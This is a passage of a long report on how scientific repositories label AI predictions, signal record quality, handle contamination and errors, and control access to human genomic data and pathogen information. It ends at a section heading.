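In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and then the text degenerated. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the decline was much smaller.

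That experiment mostly replaced human text with machine text, which is harsher than what usually happens in science. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, instead added each round's output to the original data, and the models did not collapse. This held for language models and for models that generate images and molecular shapes. Biology is closer to adding data than replacing it, because experimental structures remain available alongside the predictions.

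The benefit depends on being able to tell predicted structures from experimental ones. The AlphaFold Database has about a thousand predictions for every experimental structure in the Protein Data Bank. If a developer drew structures at random from an unlabelled mixture of the two, only about one in a thousand would be experimental.

Developers sometimes want to train on machine-made data. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 partly on an earlier version's predictions for about 350,000 proteins, after filtering out the less confident ones, and this made the system more accurate. Labels accompanied by confidence scores would let other developers select predictions in the same way. Without labels, developers may mistake another model's predictions for experimental results when they test a new model.

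Current rules identify computed predictions much better for structures than for sequences. The Protein Data Bank refuses purely computed models, and identifiers in the AlphaFold Database begin with "AF". That prefix marks an entry as a prediction for as long as people keep the identifier. The XM prefix does the same for predicted records in RefSeq. A notice on a website would be less reliable, because people copy files without it.

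GenBank has no comparable label for AI designs. NCBI accepts synthetic sequences, such as the DNA rings that laboratories use to carry genes into cells, but the word "synthetic" does not show whether a person or an AI system designed the sequence. Kodama and colleagues describe the INSDC's new specifications, which define ten types of data, none of them specifically for AI-designed sequences. The specifications define a sample by its biological source and a sequence as something that scientists assemble from a machine's readings. A design that exists only on a computer has no biological source or machine readings. The INSDC partners intend to keep revising the specifications, so they could add a field for AI origin without negotiating a new agreement.

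## How do repositories tell users that an entry may be wrong?

A scientist who knows that an AI model made a record still has to decide whether to believe it. Repositories faced this problem long before AI, because people also misread measurements and copy each other's mistakes. The Protein Data Bank publishes a quality report on each structure, UniProt separates entries that an expert has reviewed from those that only software has annotated, and GenBank marks some sequences as unverified. AlphaFold's predictions come with confidence scores.

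### Validation reports for protein structures

To find a protein's structure by X-ray crystallography, a scientist records the pattern of spots that X-rays make after passing through a crystal, uses the pattern to calculate a map of the electrons, and builds a model of the atoms to fit the map. In the late 1980s, some crystallographers began to realise that their models varied in reliability and that a few were completely wrong, according to *Community recommendations on cryoEM data archiving and validation*. The Protein Data Bank's validation reports grew out of that concern. Three of their measures are especially useful:

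- Resolution describes how much detail the X-ray data contain. The unit is the ångström (Å), one ten-billionth of a metre, and smaller numbers are better. At about 1 Å the map shows every atom, but at 3 Å or more it shows only the outline of the chain, and the scientist has to infer where the atoms are.
- R-free measures how badly the model predicts X-ray data that the scientist set aside, so lower is better.
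- The clashscore is the number of pairs of atoms that are implausibly close together, per thousand atoms. A model with 5,000 atoms and 20 such pairs has a clashscore of 4.

R-free measures how well a model fits data that scientists didn't use to adjust it. Scientists repeatedly adjust a model to improve its fit, so a good fit to the same data proves little. They therefore set aside about 10% of the measurements before they start and use them only for checking. The ordinary R-value measures the fit to the rest. RCSB PDB's *Guide to Understanding PDB Data* says that a perfect model would have an R-value of 0 and a random set of atoms about 0.63. Typical R-values are about 0.20, and R-free is usually a little higher, at about 0.26.

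That typical figure now looks generous, since roughly three-quarters of the about 179,000 entries with an R-free in RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* score below 0.26. About 4% score 0.30 or more. A user without training would not know this, so the validation report also ranks each structure against the whole archive and against structures of similar resolution. Read, Adams and colleagues (2011) recommended these rankings in *A New Generation of Crystallographic Validation Tools for the Protein Data Bank* because people can understand them without memorising a target for every measure. One drawback they foresaw is that an old structure's rank falls as newer structures improve, even though the old structure has not changed.

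A structure can rank well overall and still be wrong in the part a user cares about. The wwPDB report therefore colours each amino acid from green to red according to how many kinds of unusual geometry it has, and adds a red dot where the model fits the map badly. wwPDB warns that an unusual amino acid may be an error or a real feature of the protein, and that telling them apart typically requires careful study of the map. This is a good reason to flag such entries rather than reject them automatically.

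### Mistaken and fabricated structures

In 2006 *Nature* published three models of parts of C3b, a human immune protein, each from a different laboratory. One differed from the other two and had physically unlikely features. Other scientists came to suspect fraud in about a dozen structures from that model's lead researcher, and the US Office of Research Integrity later confirmed their suspicions.

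Read and colleagues write that their recommended checks would have flagged all the high-profile wrong or fabricated structures they discuss. This is encouraging, but they chose the checks knowing about these cases. A more careful forger can also start from real data. *The four Rs and crystal structure analysis* describes fabricated small-molecule structures, published between about 2004 and 2011, whose authors supported them with genuine measurements taken from other people's papers.

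Removing a fabricated structure can take much longer than detecting it. The Protein Data Bank's policy was to remove an entry only if its depositor agreed, and the depositor of the C3b model did not agree to a retraction. The journal retracted the paper describing the model anyway in 2016, ten years after publishing it. *Twilight reloaded* calls the policy insufficient, partly because wrong entries spoil studies that draw on many structures. A repository can respect a depositor's ownership of a record and still put a prominent warning on it while an investigation continues.

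Honest mistakes have caused as much trouble. Between 2001 and 2005, one laboratory published structures of MsbA and EmrE, two proteins that move molecules across cell membranes. Its in-house software had swapped two columns of data, which inverted the map used to build the structures into its mirror image. In 2006 other scientists published evidence of significant errors, and the laboratory retracted five papers. The Protein Data Bank moved the five matching entries to its obsolete archive (Jeffrey 2009, *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*).

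Outsiders can correct such mistakes sooner when they have the original measurements. *The science is in the data* describes how a group published what it thought was a structure of two different human proteins bound together. Critics noticed that the quality statistics were exceptionally poor, downloaded the X-ray data and found that two copies of one of the proteins fitted much better. The group then deposited a corrected structure. Someone who doubts an AI prediction has no such data to download, and has to run an experiment or find an existing one.

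### Labels on sequences

GenBank's staff check submissions for biological plausibility. If they cannot verify a sequence, its organism or its annotation, they may add "UNVERIFIED" to the start of the record's description and leave the record out of the databases that BLAST searches. NCBI's *Unverified Comment* lists common reasons for the label, such as a gene with an unexplained stop signal in the middle, or a submitter who did not answer the staff's questions. To remove the label, the submitter must send corrected information with evidence, such as a laboratory result or a comparison with related sequences.

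Leaving a record out of BLAST is more effective than a warning label alone, because scientists can't copy from a record they never find. However, a record gets the label only if someone notices a problem. A record without the label has passed GenBank's checks, but nobody has necessarily confirmed that the protein does what the annotation claims.

In January 2026 UniProt (2026) had 574,627 entries in its reviewed section, Swiss-Prot, and about 202.6 million in its unreviewed section, TrEMBL, so experts had reviewed fewer than three in every thousand. UniProt also attaches evidence codes to individual statements within an entry. Each code shows what kind of evidence supports the statement and whether a person or a program drew the conclusion. For example, ECO:0000269 means that a curator relied on a published experiment. Conclusions based on sequence similarity have separate codes for a curator's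 judgement and a program's.

The codes matter because an entry can be marked "reviewed" without being confirmed by experiment. In the November 2026 release of Swiss-Prot, only 21.2% of entries had direct evidence that the protein exists. For another 66.9%, curators inferred its existence from similar proteins in other organisms. These figures cover only evidence that the protein exists, not evidence of what it does.

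Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024) report in *UniProt* that a Google language model has given descriptive names to more than 28 million proteins that UniProt previously called "uncharacterized". They also report that when UniProt invited outside teams to predict where proteins bind metals, every team's predictions included many false positives. A name like "zinc transporter" looks the same whether it came from an experiment or a language model, so a user has to check the evidence behind it. UniProt lets users trace a statement to a publication, a rule or an algorithm, according to *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases*.

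### How wrong labels spread

Most proteins in public databases get their supposed function from a similar protein that already has a label. Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often this goes wrong for enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. They chose 37 enzyme families that biochemists had studied thoroughly and took 7,255 sequences labelled as members from four databases. They then tested each sequence in four steps:

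1. Does it resemble the wider group of related enzymes, called a superfamily?
2. Does it resemble the particular family?
3. Does it have the amino acids that the reaction needs?
4. Is the resemblance to the family close enough?

A sequence that failed any step counted as mislabelled. In Swiss-Prot, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the three databases that relied mainly on software, including TrEMBL and GenBank's protein collection, the average error rate ranged from 5% to 63% depending on the superfamily. About 85% of the errors in GenBank's collection were labels more specific than the evidence supported. For instance, a program had placed a sequence in the right superfamily but assigned it the wrong reaction.

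Mislabelling became more common as sequencing became faster. Almost none of the relevant sequences submitted in 1993 had a wrong label, but about 40% of those submitted in 2005 did. When Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the mislabelled sequences, 96% still had the same label and only three had been corrected.

The test seems sound. Laboratories later worked out the function of 27 of the sequences, and the method had classified 26 of them correctly. However, the families came from superfamilies whose members look alike but do different things. Mistakes are easiest to make in such groups, so the 40% figure should not be applied to every protein in GenBank.

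Laboratory work has since found a similar problem elsewhere. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021) tested 122 sequences from one class of enzymes and inferred that at least 78% of the class might be mislabelled. This result again covers only a single class, chosen partly because little was known about it.

Copying can turn a modest error rate into a large one. Suppose a label starts out correct and each transfer to a new protein has a 5% chance of introducing an error. If errors are independent and never cancel out, about 23% of labels are wrong after five transfers (1 − 0.95⁵), 40% after ten, and more than half after fourteen.

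If every laboratory instead copied directly from the original experiment, the error would stay at 5% however many proteins received the label. This is a strong reason to record where each label came from. UniProt's main rule-based system keeps the chain of copies short by transferring experimentally verified annotations to unstudied proteins. A model trained on all existing labels may lose this advantage, because it can learn from the copies as well as the originals.

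### DNA from the wrong organism

A sequence can also be accurate but come from something other than the organism being studied. Bacteria get into samples, laboratory workers leave traces of their own DNA, and software may assemble the stray fragments into that organism's genome. *Terminating contamination* (Steinegger and Salzberg, 2020) presents Conterminator, a program for finding such fragments across entire databases.

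Conterminator divides life into five broad groups, such as animals, plants, and bacteria together with archaea. It searches for stretches of at least 100 DNA letters that are at least 90% identical in organisms from different groups. Such matches should almost never occur naturally. If a short fragment in one genome matches a much longer piece of DNA from another group, it reports the short one as probable contamination. Comparing every sequence in RefSeq with every other by BLAST would have taken a single processor about 30,000 years. Conterminator processed the larger GenBank collection in 12 days on one powerful computer.

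"Terminating contamination" reports 2,161,746 contaminated sequences in GenBank (0.54% of entries) and 114,035 in RefSeq (0.34%). Even the best-studied genomes contained contamination. The reference genome of the worm *C. elegans* included about 4,200 letters of DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that laboratories feed to the worms. One alternative section of the human reference genome ended in about 18,000 letters from another bacterium.

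Even at half a percent, these errors matter because they can look like discoveries. Conterminator found 185 nearly identical "proteins" in very different bacteria. The sequences matched sheep DNA, which had probably contaminated all of the samples. A biologist who didn't know this might conclude that evolution had preserved something important.

Some of this contamination has since been removed. The turkey genome was the most contaminated in RefSeq, with 6,698 suspect fragments, and its authors removed them all after Steinegger and Salzberg contacted them. NCBI later developed a faster screening tool, FCS-GX, and ran it on GenBank's genomes as of April 2023. *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* reports about 23.4 million suspect sequences, containing 0.16% of the bases screened. That is about ten times the count from three years earlier, but the two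 counts aren't directly comparable because the tools use different methods. By NCBI's own measure, the contaminated share had remained steady over time. NCBI also used the tool to clean RefSeq, reducing detected contamination to about 0.01% of bases.

NCBI could clean RefSeq because it owns the database, but cleaning GenBank depends mostly on submitters. UniProt's recent removals, which Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder counted, were meant to reduce repetition, so its remaining labels are not necessarily more accurate.

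### What AlphaFold's confidence scores measure

AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT, short for "predicted local distance difference test". The test itself compares a model with a known structure. For each amino acid, it calculates the percentage of distances to all neighbours within 15 Å that the model reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, then averages the four percentages.

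Suppose an amino acid has 40 neighbours, and the model gets 30 of the distances right to within 0.5 Å, 36 to within 1 Å, 38 to within 2 Å and all 40 to within 4 Å. The percentages are 75, 90, 95 and 100, so the score is 90. When AlphaFold makes a new prediction there is no known structure to compare it with, so it estimates what the score would be. That estimate is pLDDT. The AlphaFold Database colours its structures by these bands:

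| pLDDT | Label | What a user can usually expect |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Very high | Accurate backbone, and usually accurate side chains |
| 70 to 90 | High | Mostly correct backbone, with less reliable side chains |
| 50 to 70 | Low | A shape to treat with caution |
| Below 50 | Very low | A shape to ignore, often in a region with no fixed structure |

The backbone is the protein's main chain, and side chains are the groups of atoms that branch off it. When Google DeepMind first published predictions for nearly all human proteins in 2021, 58% of the amino acids scored above 70 and 36% scored above 90. A low score does not always mean AlphaFold failed, because many proteins have floppy stretches that never settle into one shape.

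Since pLDDT covers only distances between nearby atoms, it can miss errors in the protein's overall arrangement. AlphaFold therefore also gives a predicted aligned error, or PAE, for every pair of amino acids. The PAE for amino acids A and B is AlphaFold's estimate, in ångströms, of how far B would be from its real position if the predicted and real structures were aligned at A.

For example, many proteins consist of two compact domains joined by a flexible link. Every amino acid in both domains might score 95 on pLDDT while the PAE between the domains is 25 Å. The shape of each domain is then probably right, but the picture is almost no guide to how the two are positioned relative to each other. A user who looks only at the colours would see a mostly dark-blue structure and could easily assume that the positioning is reliable too.

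### How the scores compare with experiments

In 2023 Tom Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold 2 predictions with 102 maps from X-ray crystallography, which they had calculated without using any existing model of the protein. Many predictions matched the maps very closely, but the average correlation with the map was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the structures scientists had deposited. Even in the parts of the predictions with the highest confidence scores, errors were about twice as large as in experimental structures, and roughly a tenth of these high-confidence predictions were too inaccurate for detailed work such as drug design. The team concluded that predictions are valuable hypotheses that still need experimental confirmation.

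In drug design, a small change in the pocket where a drug binds can matter a great deal. A Stanford group led by Ron Dror found in 2023 that AlphaFold 2 predicted the shape of these pockets much better than older modelling methods. But when the group used software to predict how drugs would sit in the pockets, the results were no better than with the older models and much worse than with experimental structures. In 2025, researchers studying nuclear receptors, a family of proteins that respond to hormones, found that AlphaFold 2 made the binding pockets 8.4% too small on average.

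AlphaFold also has difficulty with proteins that change shape. In 2024 Lauren Porter's group at the NIH tested it on proteins known to switch between two different folds. AlphaFold found the alternative fold for about 35% of those that were probably in its training data, but for only one of seven that were not. Its confidence scores also tended to be higher for the wrong structures. This suggests that AlphaFold had partly memorised the folds it got right, so a fair test needs structures that were not in its training data.

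None of these results makes pLDDT a bad score. It estimates how closely a prediction resembles an experimental structure, and on average it does so well. Users often want to know something else:

| Purpose | Score to check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a protein's general shape | pLDDT along the whole chain | Whether the protein has other shapes |
| See how two domains fit together | PAE between them | Whether they move |
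| Design a drug | pLDDT around the pocket | How the pocket changes when a drug binds |
| Judge the effect of a mutation | Neither | Whether the altered protein still folds and works |

A search for something rare in a huge database can also return mostly false hits, even when errors are uncommon. Suppose, using invented rates, that one protein in 100,000 has an unusual shape and that AlphaFold confidently but wrongly predicts this shape for one in 10,000. Among 200 million predictions, about 2,000 would be real examples and 20,000 would be false, so only one in eleven hits would be real. Anyone who searches for surprising results will tend to collect errors, and a host could warn users about this on its search page.

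Even a pLDDT of 95 is still an estimate, unlike a computer's verdict on a formalized proof.

### Were GNoME's crystals discovered?

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 were the most stable and so the most promising to make. DeepMind called the crystals discoveries and compared the result to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. The announcement started a dispute about what such predictions establish.

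GNoME proposes arrangements of atoms and estimates their energy. The team then checked the promising ones with a standard method from quantum physics. A crystal counted as stable if no mixture of known competing materials with the same atoms would have lower energy. By the end, more than 80% of the structures GNoME predicted to be stable passed this check, which is impressive but compares one calculation with another.

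A crystal that is stable by this definition may still be impossible to make by any known route, and the calculation ignores the effects of heat. The definition also excludes some useful materials. Diamond has slightly higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, so it would not count as stable, yet it lasts for billions of years.

Google DeepMind's best evidence was that other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This shows that GNoME can find real materials, but not what share of the remaining 380,000 or so could be made, because hardly anyone had tried.

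In 2024, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the compounds predicted to be stable. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too rare for practical use. They also objected to the word "material", which they think implies that a substance has some use. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the crystals that others had made.

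GNoME's list of candidate compounds could save chemists a lot of fruitless calculation. But calling them discoveries was an overstatement, because a chemist normally has to make a compound and confirm its structure before claiming to have discovered it.

Even making the compound may not settle whether the prediction was right. A paper published alongside GNoME's reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, all of which calculations had predicted to be stable. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that none of them was new. They argued that in about two-thirds of the cases, the calculation had put two kinds of metal atom in separate, regular positions, while the real sample was probably a known compound in which the metals were mixed at random. The two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns.

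A host could avoid much of this confusion by giving each crystal a status, as UniProt does to show the evidence that a protein exists. An entry might start as "predicted stable", become "synthesised" when a laboratory reports making it, and become "structure confirmed" only after an independent group has checked the measurements. For an entry to reach the last status, the laboratory would have to deposit its X-ray data so that critics could test the claim, as Palgrave and Schoop did.

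## How is access to sensitive human genomic data decided?

Users can check a record's quality only if they can see it, and repositories keep many human DNA records out of public view. Volunteers in a medical study usually let scientists use their genomes and health records, but few agree to make both public. Repositories remove the volunteers' names but still restrict access, because a genome can identify a person even without a name.

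### Why removing names is not enough

Geneticists compare people at markers, positions in the genome where people commonly carry different letters. Everyone has two copies of nearly every marker, one from each parent. At a marker where two letters are equally common, two unrelated people have a three in eight chance of carrying the same pair. Across 30 independent markers like this, the chance of a match at every one is about one in six trillion. Anyone who has a person's DNA profile, perhaps from an ancestry test, could therefore find that person in a collection with the names removed and read the medical details stored with the genome.

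Until 2008 geneticists generally assumed that group averages were safe to publish. Researchers studying a disease often posted how common each genetic variant was among their patients, partly to avoid releasing individual records. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed that these averages can reveal whether a particular person took part in a study. They were mainly interested in forensics, where an investigator may want to know whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixture left by many people.

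Their method needs the person's DNA profile, the study's averages and the averages for a reference population of similar ancestry. For each marker, it calculates:

|person − reference population| − |person − study group|

Each term is the frequency of one of the letters, such as A. A person's frequency is 0, 0.5 or 1 for zero, one or two copies of A. The result is positive when the person's frequency is closer to the study group's than to the reference population's.

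Suppose a study has 100 patients, and A has a frequency of 0.300 in the reference population. One patient, Anna, has two copies, so her frequency is 1. If the other 99 patients match the reference population exactly, Anna raises the group's average to 0.307. The comparison gives |1 − 0.300| − |1 − 0.307| = 0.700 − 0.693 = 0.007.

That marker alone proves nothing, because chance differences among the other patients typically shift the average by about 0.03. But chance raises the result at some markers and lowers it at others, while Anna's own DNA always raises it. Averaged over 50,000 independent markers like this one, her effect would be about 20 times the typical chance variation. In practice the margin is smaller, because neighbouring markers are correlated and no reference population matches perfectly.

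In simulations by Homer and colleagues, 25,000 markers were enough to detect a person who had contributed 1% of the DNA in a mixture, a result that would occur by chance less than once in a million times. In the laboratory, the team also mixed DNA from more than 200 people. It correctly identified every contributor it tested and did not wrongly include anyone else. In mixtures of DNA from two people, a parent's DNA profile was enough to detect a son or daughter.

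Membership of a study can itself be sensitive. If everyone in the study has schizophrenia, showing that a person took part reveals their diagnosis.

### Why NIH reopened the averages

In 2008 the NIH and the Wellcome Trust ended open access to summary data from genomic studies, so scientists had to apply for averages much as they did for individual records. In 2018 the NIH reopened most of the summary data but let institutions keep the results of especially sensitive studies under controlled access.

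The reversal was reasonable. An attacker must already have the target's DNA profile, which itself reveals a lot about their health. The method also gets weaker as studies grow. With the same 50,000 markers, Anna's effect would be about six times the chance variation in a study of 1,000 people, but less than the chance variation in a study of 100,000. Scientists also need the averages to combine results from many studies. Small studies of stigmatised conditions are still exposed, so the exception for sensitive studies is worth having.

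The NIH has tightened other rules, but a draft policy still gives genomic summary results as an example of data that typically should not need access controls (NIH, 2025).

### How a committee approves a request

Individual records are still mostly under controlled access. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, examined the NIH's system in GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025). A request for data goes through these stages:

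1. **Consent.** Volunteers agree to certain uses when they join a study. They may allow only research on heart disease, for example, or exclude companies. Their institution tells the NIH about these limits when it submits the data.
2. **Removing identifiers.** The institution replaces names and other identifying details with random codes and keeps the key.
3. **Application.** A scientist who wants the data describes the project. The scientist's own university usually has to review the terms as well.
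4. **Committee.** A data access committee checks that the project fits the consent and considers whether it could harm a group of people, for instance by encouraging discrimination.
5. **Agreement.** Approved users promise to do only the research they described, not to identify anyone, to keep the data secure and to report a breach within 24 hours.
6. **Renewal.** Users report their progress and reapply every year. When the project ends, they must destroy the data.
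7. **Sanctions.** If users break the terms, the NIH can demand a plan to fix the problem or suspend their access.

In the 2023 financial year the committees received about 47,200 requests and approved roughly 78%. They mainly check whether the volunteers agreed to this kind of research. They don't have to decide whether a project is the best use of the data, as a grant panel would.

The later stages are weaker. The NIH confirmed 40 violations between July 2018 and May 2024, 36 of which involved restricted data. Ten were failures to cite the database in a paper. More serious violations included seven cases of research outside the approved request and seven security breaches, such as compromised servers. The NIH imposed penalties in eight cases, and often imposed none when researchers reported and quickly corrected their own mistakes.

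Forty violations are few compared with tens of thousands of requests a year, but the count is a poor measure of how well users behave. The NIH learned of violations from renewal forms, researchers' own reports and whistleblowers, and did not routinely audit security measures such as encryption. GAO recommended proactive monitoring, but NIH officials replied that comprehensive reviews would be difficult with so much research to oversee. Random audits of a few hundred users would cost much less and would give the NIH a first estimate of how many violations it misses.

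### What the delays cost

Learned, Durbin and colleagues (2019) describe the system from an applicant's side in *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data*. Their project at the University of California, Santa Cruz compares a sick child's tumour with more than 11,000 others to look for possible treatments. A straightforward application took two to three months on average, and a complicated one took up to six. The team typically waited five to six months before it could use a dataset, including the time to prepare the data.

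Some of that time was wasted. In one case the team waited months for permission, downloaded the files and found whole genomes instead of the measurements of gene activity it needed. The right data were in a different, mislabelled dataset, so the team had to apply again. Over about two years, it also spent around 350 hours processing 166 samples that turned out to be too poor to use.

These figures reflect only one team's experience, but other evidence is consistent with them. In an earlier survey, *The need to redefine genomic data sharing*, 52% of respondents named repository approval as a bottleneck. *Genomic data sharing in research across Europe* (2025) reports that partners in a cancer project had different access procedures, which were unclear enough to require discussions with data owners and lawyers. *An open access pilot freely sharing cancer genomic data from participants* notes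 that scientists use controlled data less often than open data. Differences between the datasets may explain part of that gap, but months of paperwork must discourage some people.

Better descriptions of datasets would avoid some of the waste without exposing anyone. In September 2026 the NIH's controlled-access repository, dbGaP, got new public study pages that list each study's design, files and other details. NCBI's *dbGaP Modernization Update* (2026) says these pages can help scientists judge whether a dataset suits them before they apply. They could prevent mistaken applications like the one on which the Santa Cruz team lost months, though they don't make the committees any faster.

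### Secure platforms instead of downloads

A signed promise is hard to enforce once thousands of laboratories have their own copies. Many hosts now use a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved users log in and run their software on the data. They can take away results, such as a table or a graph, but cannot copy out the data.

The NIH's All of Us programme works this way. By June 2026 it offered more than 535,000 whole genomes (NIH, 2026). Its platform alerts staff when someone moves a large amount of data, and the programme carries out random audits. Users may not publish results about groups of fewer than 20 participants. This rule protects people with rare conditions, but Homer's method worked on much larger groups. A minimum group size is therefore not enough when a user wants to publish averages for hundreds of thousands of markers.

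Hosts often plan such systems with the Five Safes, a checklist that British government statisticians developed in the early 2000s:

| Check | Question | Example for genomic data |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use? | A committee compares the proposal with the volunteers' consent |
| Safe people | Can the host trust the users? | Users prove their identity, take training and sign an agreement |
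| Safe settings | Does the system prevent misuse? | Users work on a monitored platform |
| Safe data | How much could the records reveal? | The host removes names and exact dates |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | Staff or software check files before they leave |

The five checks work together, so a host can relax one if another is strong. For example, a host that controls outputs well can let users see more detailed records. But the host has to be sure that the strong check works, and two large platforms have had trouble with this.

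One was All of Us itself. *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity*, an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that the NIH had not ensured that the organisation running the platform limited users' access as the programme's rules required. The rules already prohibited users from downloading detailed participant data, and the auditors recommended a technical control to prevent it. They marked that recommendation as implemented in April 2026, according to HHS OIG's *NIH cybersecurity oversight*.

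The other was UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic information on about 500,000 British volunteers. In April 2026 it found participants' data for sale on a Chinese website owned by Alibaba. The data had no names or addresses but could include gender and month and year of birth, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *500,000 patients' data for sale online after UK Biobank breach*. UK Biobank had made the data available to three academic institutions, and UK Biobank's *A message to our participants* calls the listings a clear breach of their contract. Alibaba removed the listings, apparently before anyone bought the data.

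UK Biobank suspended the three institutions and then paused everyone's access while it investigated. Its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) states that someone had removed the data from the charity's cloud platform. In terms of the Five Safes, UK Biobank had checked the people and the project, but its check on outputs failed. It has since strictly limited the size of files that users can take off the platform. This should stop someone from copying the whole collection at once, though a small file can still hold sensitive details about a few people.

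Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, conclude from the case that hosts must keep overseeing the data after they approve a user. They want audit logs, and they want institutions to be accountable for what their researchers do. The NIH's experience supports their conclusion, because its committees examine every request but the agency rarely checks what happens afterwards.

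Secure platforms can also be expensive for users. When a children's hospital moved its cancer data to its own cloud, the Santa Cruz team faced an initial estimate of more than $50,000 to analyse about 900 samples. The team negotiated a lower price, but a small laboratory might have given up. A host that requires people to use its computers should set aside money for users who cannot pay.

### Reusable researcher credentials

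A scientist who applies to five repositories may have to prove the same things to each. To reduce this repetition, the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body, has designed a digital Passport that holds signed statements about a scientist, much as a travel passport holds visas. A university issues a statement that the scientist works there, and a data access committee issues another that it has approved the scientist for a particular dataset. When the scientist logs in to a repository, software checks the signatures and expiry dates and gives access only to the data the statements cover.

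A credential can save days of identity checks, but a committee still has to decide whether a new project fits the volunteers' consent. Repositories could also use credentials to tell each other when they suspend a scientist. That would have been useful after the UK Biobank breach, but it would make mistakes more harmful, because a scientist wrongly suspended by one repository could lose access everywhere. Any such system would need an independent appeals process, which GISAID's users did not have.

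### The NIH's country ban

Access also depends on where the applicant's institution is, regardless of the project. Since April 2025, the NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) has barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from the agency's controlled-access repositories and their data. A year earlier, the NIH had told its committees to reject new requests from these countries.

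The ban mostly affects China. Researchers in the six countries made roughly 3,300 requests in the 2023 financial year, about 7% of the total, and almost all of these came from China. Until then, the committees had approved their requests at about the same rate as everyone else's.

US intelligence agencies warn that foreign governments could use Americans' genomes to build profiles for surveillance or coercion. The NIH told GAO that requests from the six countries took a lot of work to review and that a few had raised doubts about who was really asking. None of the 40 confirmed violations involved those countries, but this is only modest reassurance because the NIH did so little auditing. A ban based on location also excludes honest scientists, and someone acting for a foreign government could still apply through a university elsewhere.

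Britain has so far taken a less rigid approach. In July 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set out issues for publicly funded data holders to consider when deciding on applications from abroad. Holders can therefore approve a good project, but each must make a difficult security judgement.

The NIH extended its rules in September 2025 with common security standards for its controlled-access repositories and a separate policy on human biospecimens, such as blood and tissue. Its draft policy of December 2025 would also require controlled access for many kinds of data about individuals, including protein measurements. Researchers could share such data openly only if the volunteers had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if a law or international agreement allowed it. Requiring users to register would not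 be enough for a repository to count as controlled. The draft was still under consideration in November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School, so the April 2025 ban remains in force.

### Models trained on controlled data

The other new rule concerns generative AI models, which produce new text, images or sequences after training on existing ones. A model may memorise parts of its training data. Researchers have recovered passages of training text from language models with suitable prompts, and a model trained on genomes might similarly reveal a participant's DNA.

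NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a model trained on controlled data, including its weights, much like the data itself. Scientists may train one if the NIH has approved that use, but they may share it only with collaborators who also have approval. They must delete the model when the project ends, though they can ask to renew the project. They also may not paste controlled data into a public chatbot.

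NIH described these rules as interim. Two months later, its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked for ways to limit leaks without discouraging innovation. The December 2025 draft policy does not propose new terms for generative models.

A temporary restriction is sensible, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have copied it. But the rule treats a model that has memorised whole genomes the same as one that has learned only broad patterns. A better rule would depend on testing. Developers could adapt Homer's comparison by checking whether a model predicts the participants' genomes better than those of similar people who were not in its training data. A clear difference would mean that an outsider with someone's DNA profile might be able to tell whether that person took part. Passing this test would not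 prove a model safe, since someone may later find a better attack, but it would give the NIH evidence for relaxing the rule. The NIH should also set a date for reviewing the rule, because the averages stayed closed for ten years.

Developers can sometimes let people use a model without releasing it. Genetic tests often read only some of a person's markers, and scientists fill in the rest by comparing them with a large set of complete genomes. The NIH allows one service that does this to use controlled data. Users upload their markers and receive encrypted results, and the server deletes the data after seven days. A host could run a generative model in the same way, but the host would have to limit and monitor queries, because someone who submits enough of them may be able to reconstruct part of the training data.

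The duty to delete a model also conflicts with good record-keeping. If a paper depends on a model that its developers had to delete, nobody can rerun the analysis or investigate a suspected error. The NIH could avoid this by having a controlled-access repository keep the weights under the same terms as the genomes. The developers would still delete their own copy, but anyone who wanted to check the paper could apply to use the model.

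## When has information about pathogens been withheld, and what came of it?

Repositories restrict access to human genomes to protect the people they came from. With the genome of a dangerous virus or bacterium, the concern is that someone might use it to cause an outbreak. Even so, GenBank publishes pathogen genomes on the same open terms as other sequences, and attempts to withhold such information have been rare. According to a paper published by the National Academies, the US government asked its biosecurity advisers to review only six manuscripts in more than a decade.

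Four American decisions are well documented:

| Subject | Who decided | What they withheld | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen genomes in public databases, 2004 | An expert committee advised the government | Nothing | – |
| The 1918 influenza virus, 2005 | Journal editors, after a federal board's review | Nothing | – |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2011–2012 | Editors and authors, on the board's advice | Methods and data | About five months for the first paper |
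| A botulinum toxin, 2013 | The lead scientist and a journal's editors | The gene sequence | 14 months |

### The 2004 advice to keep genomes open

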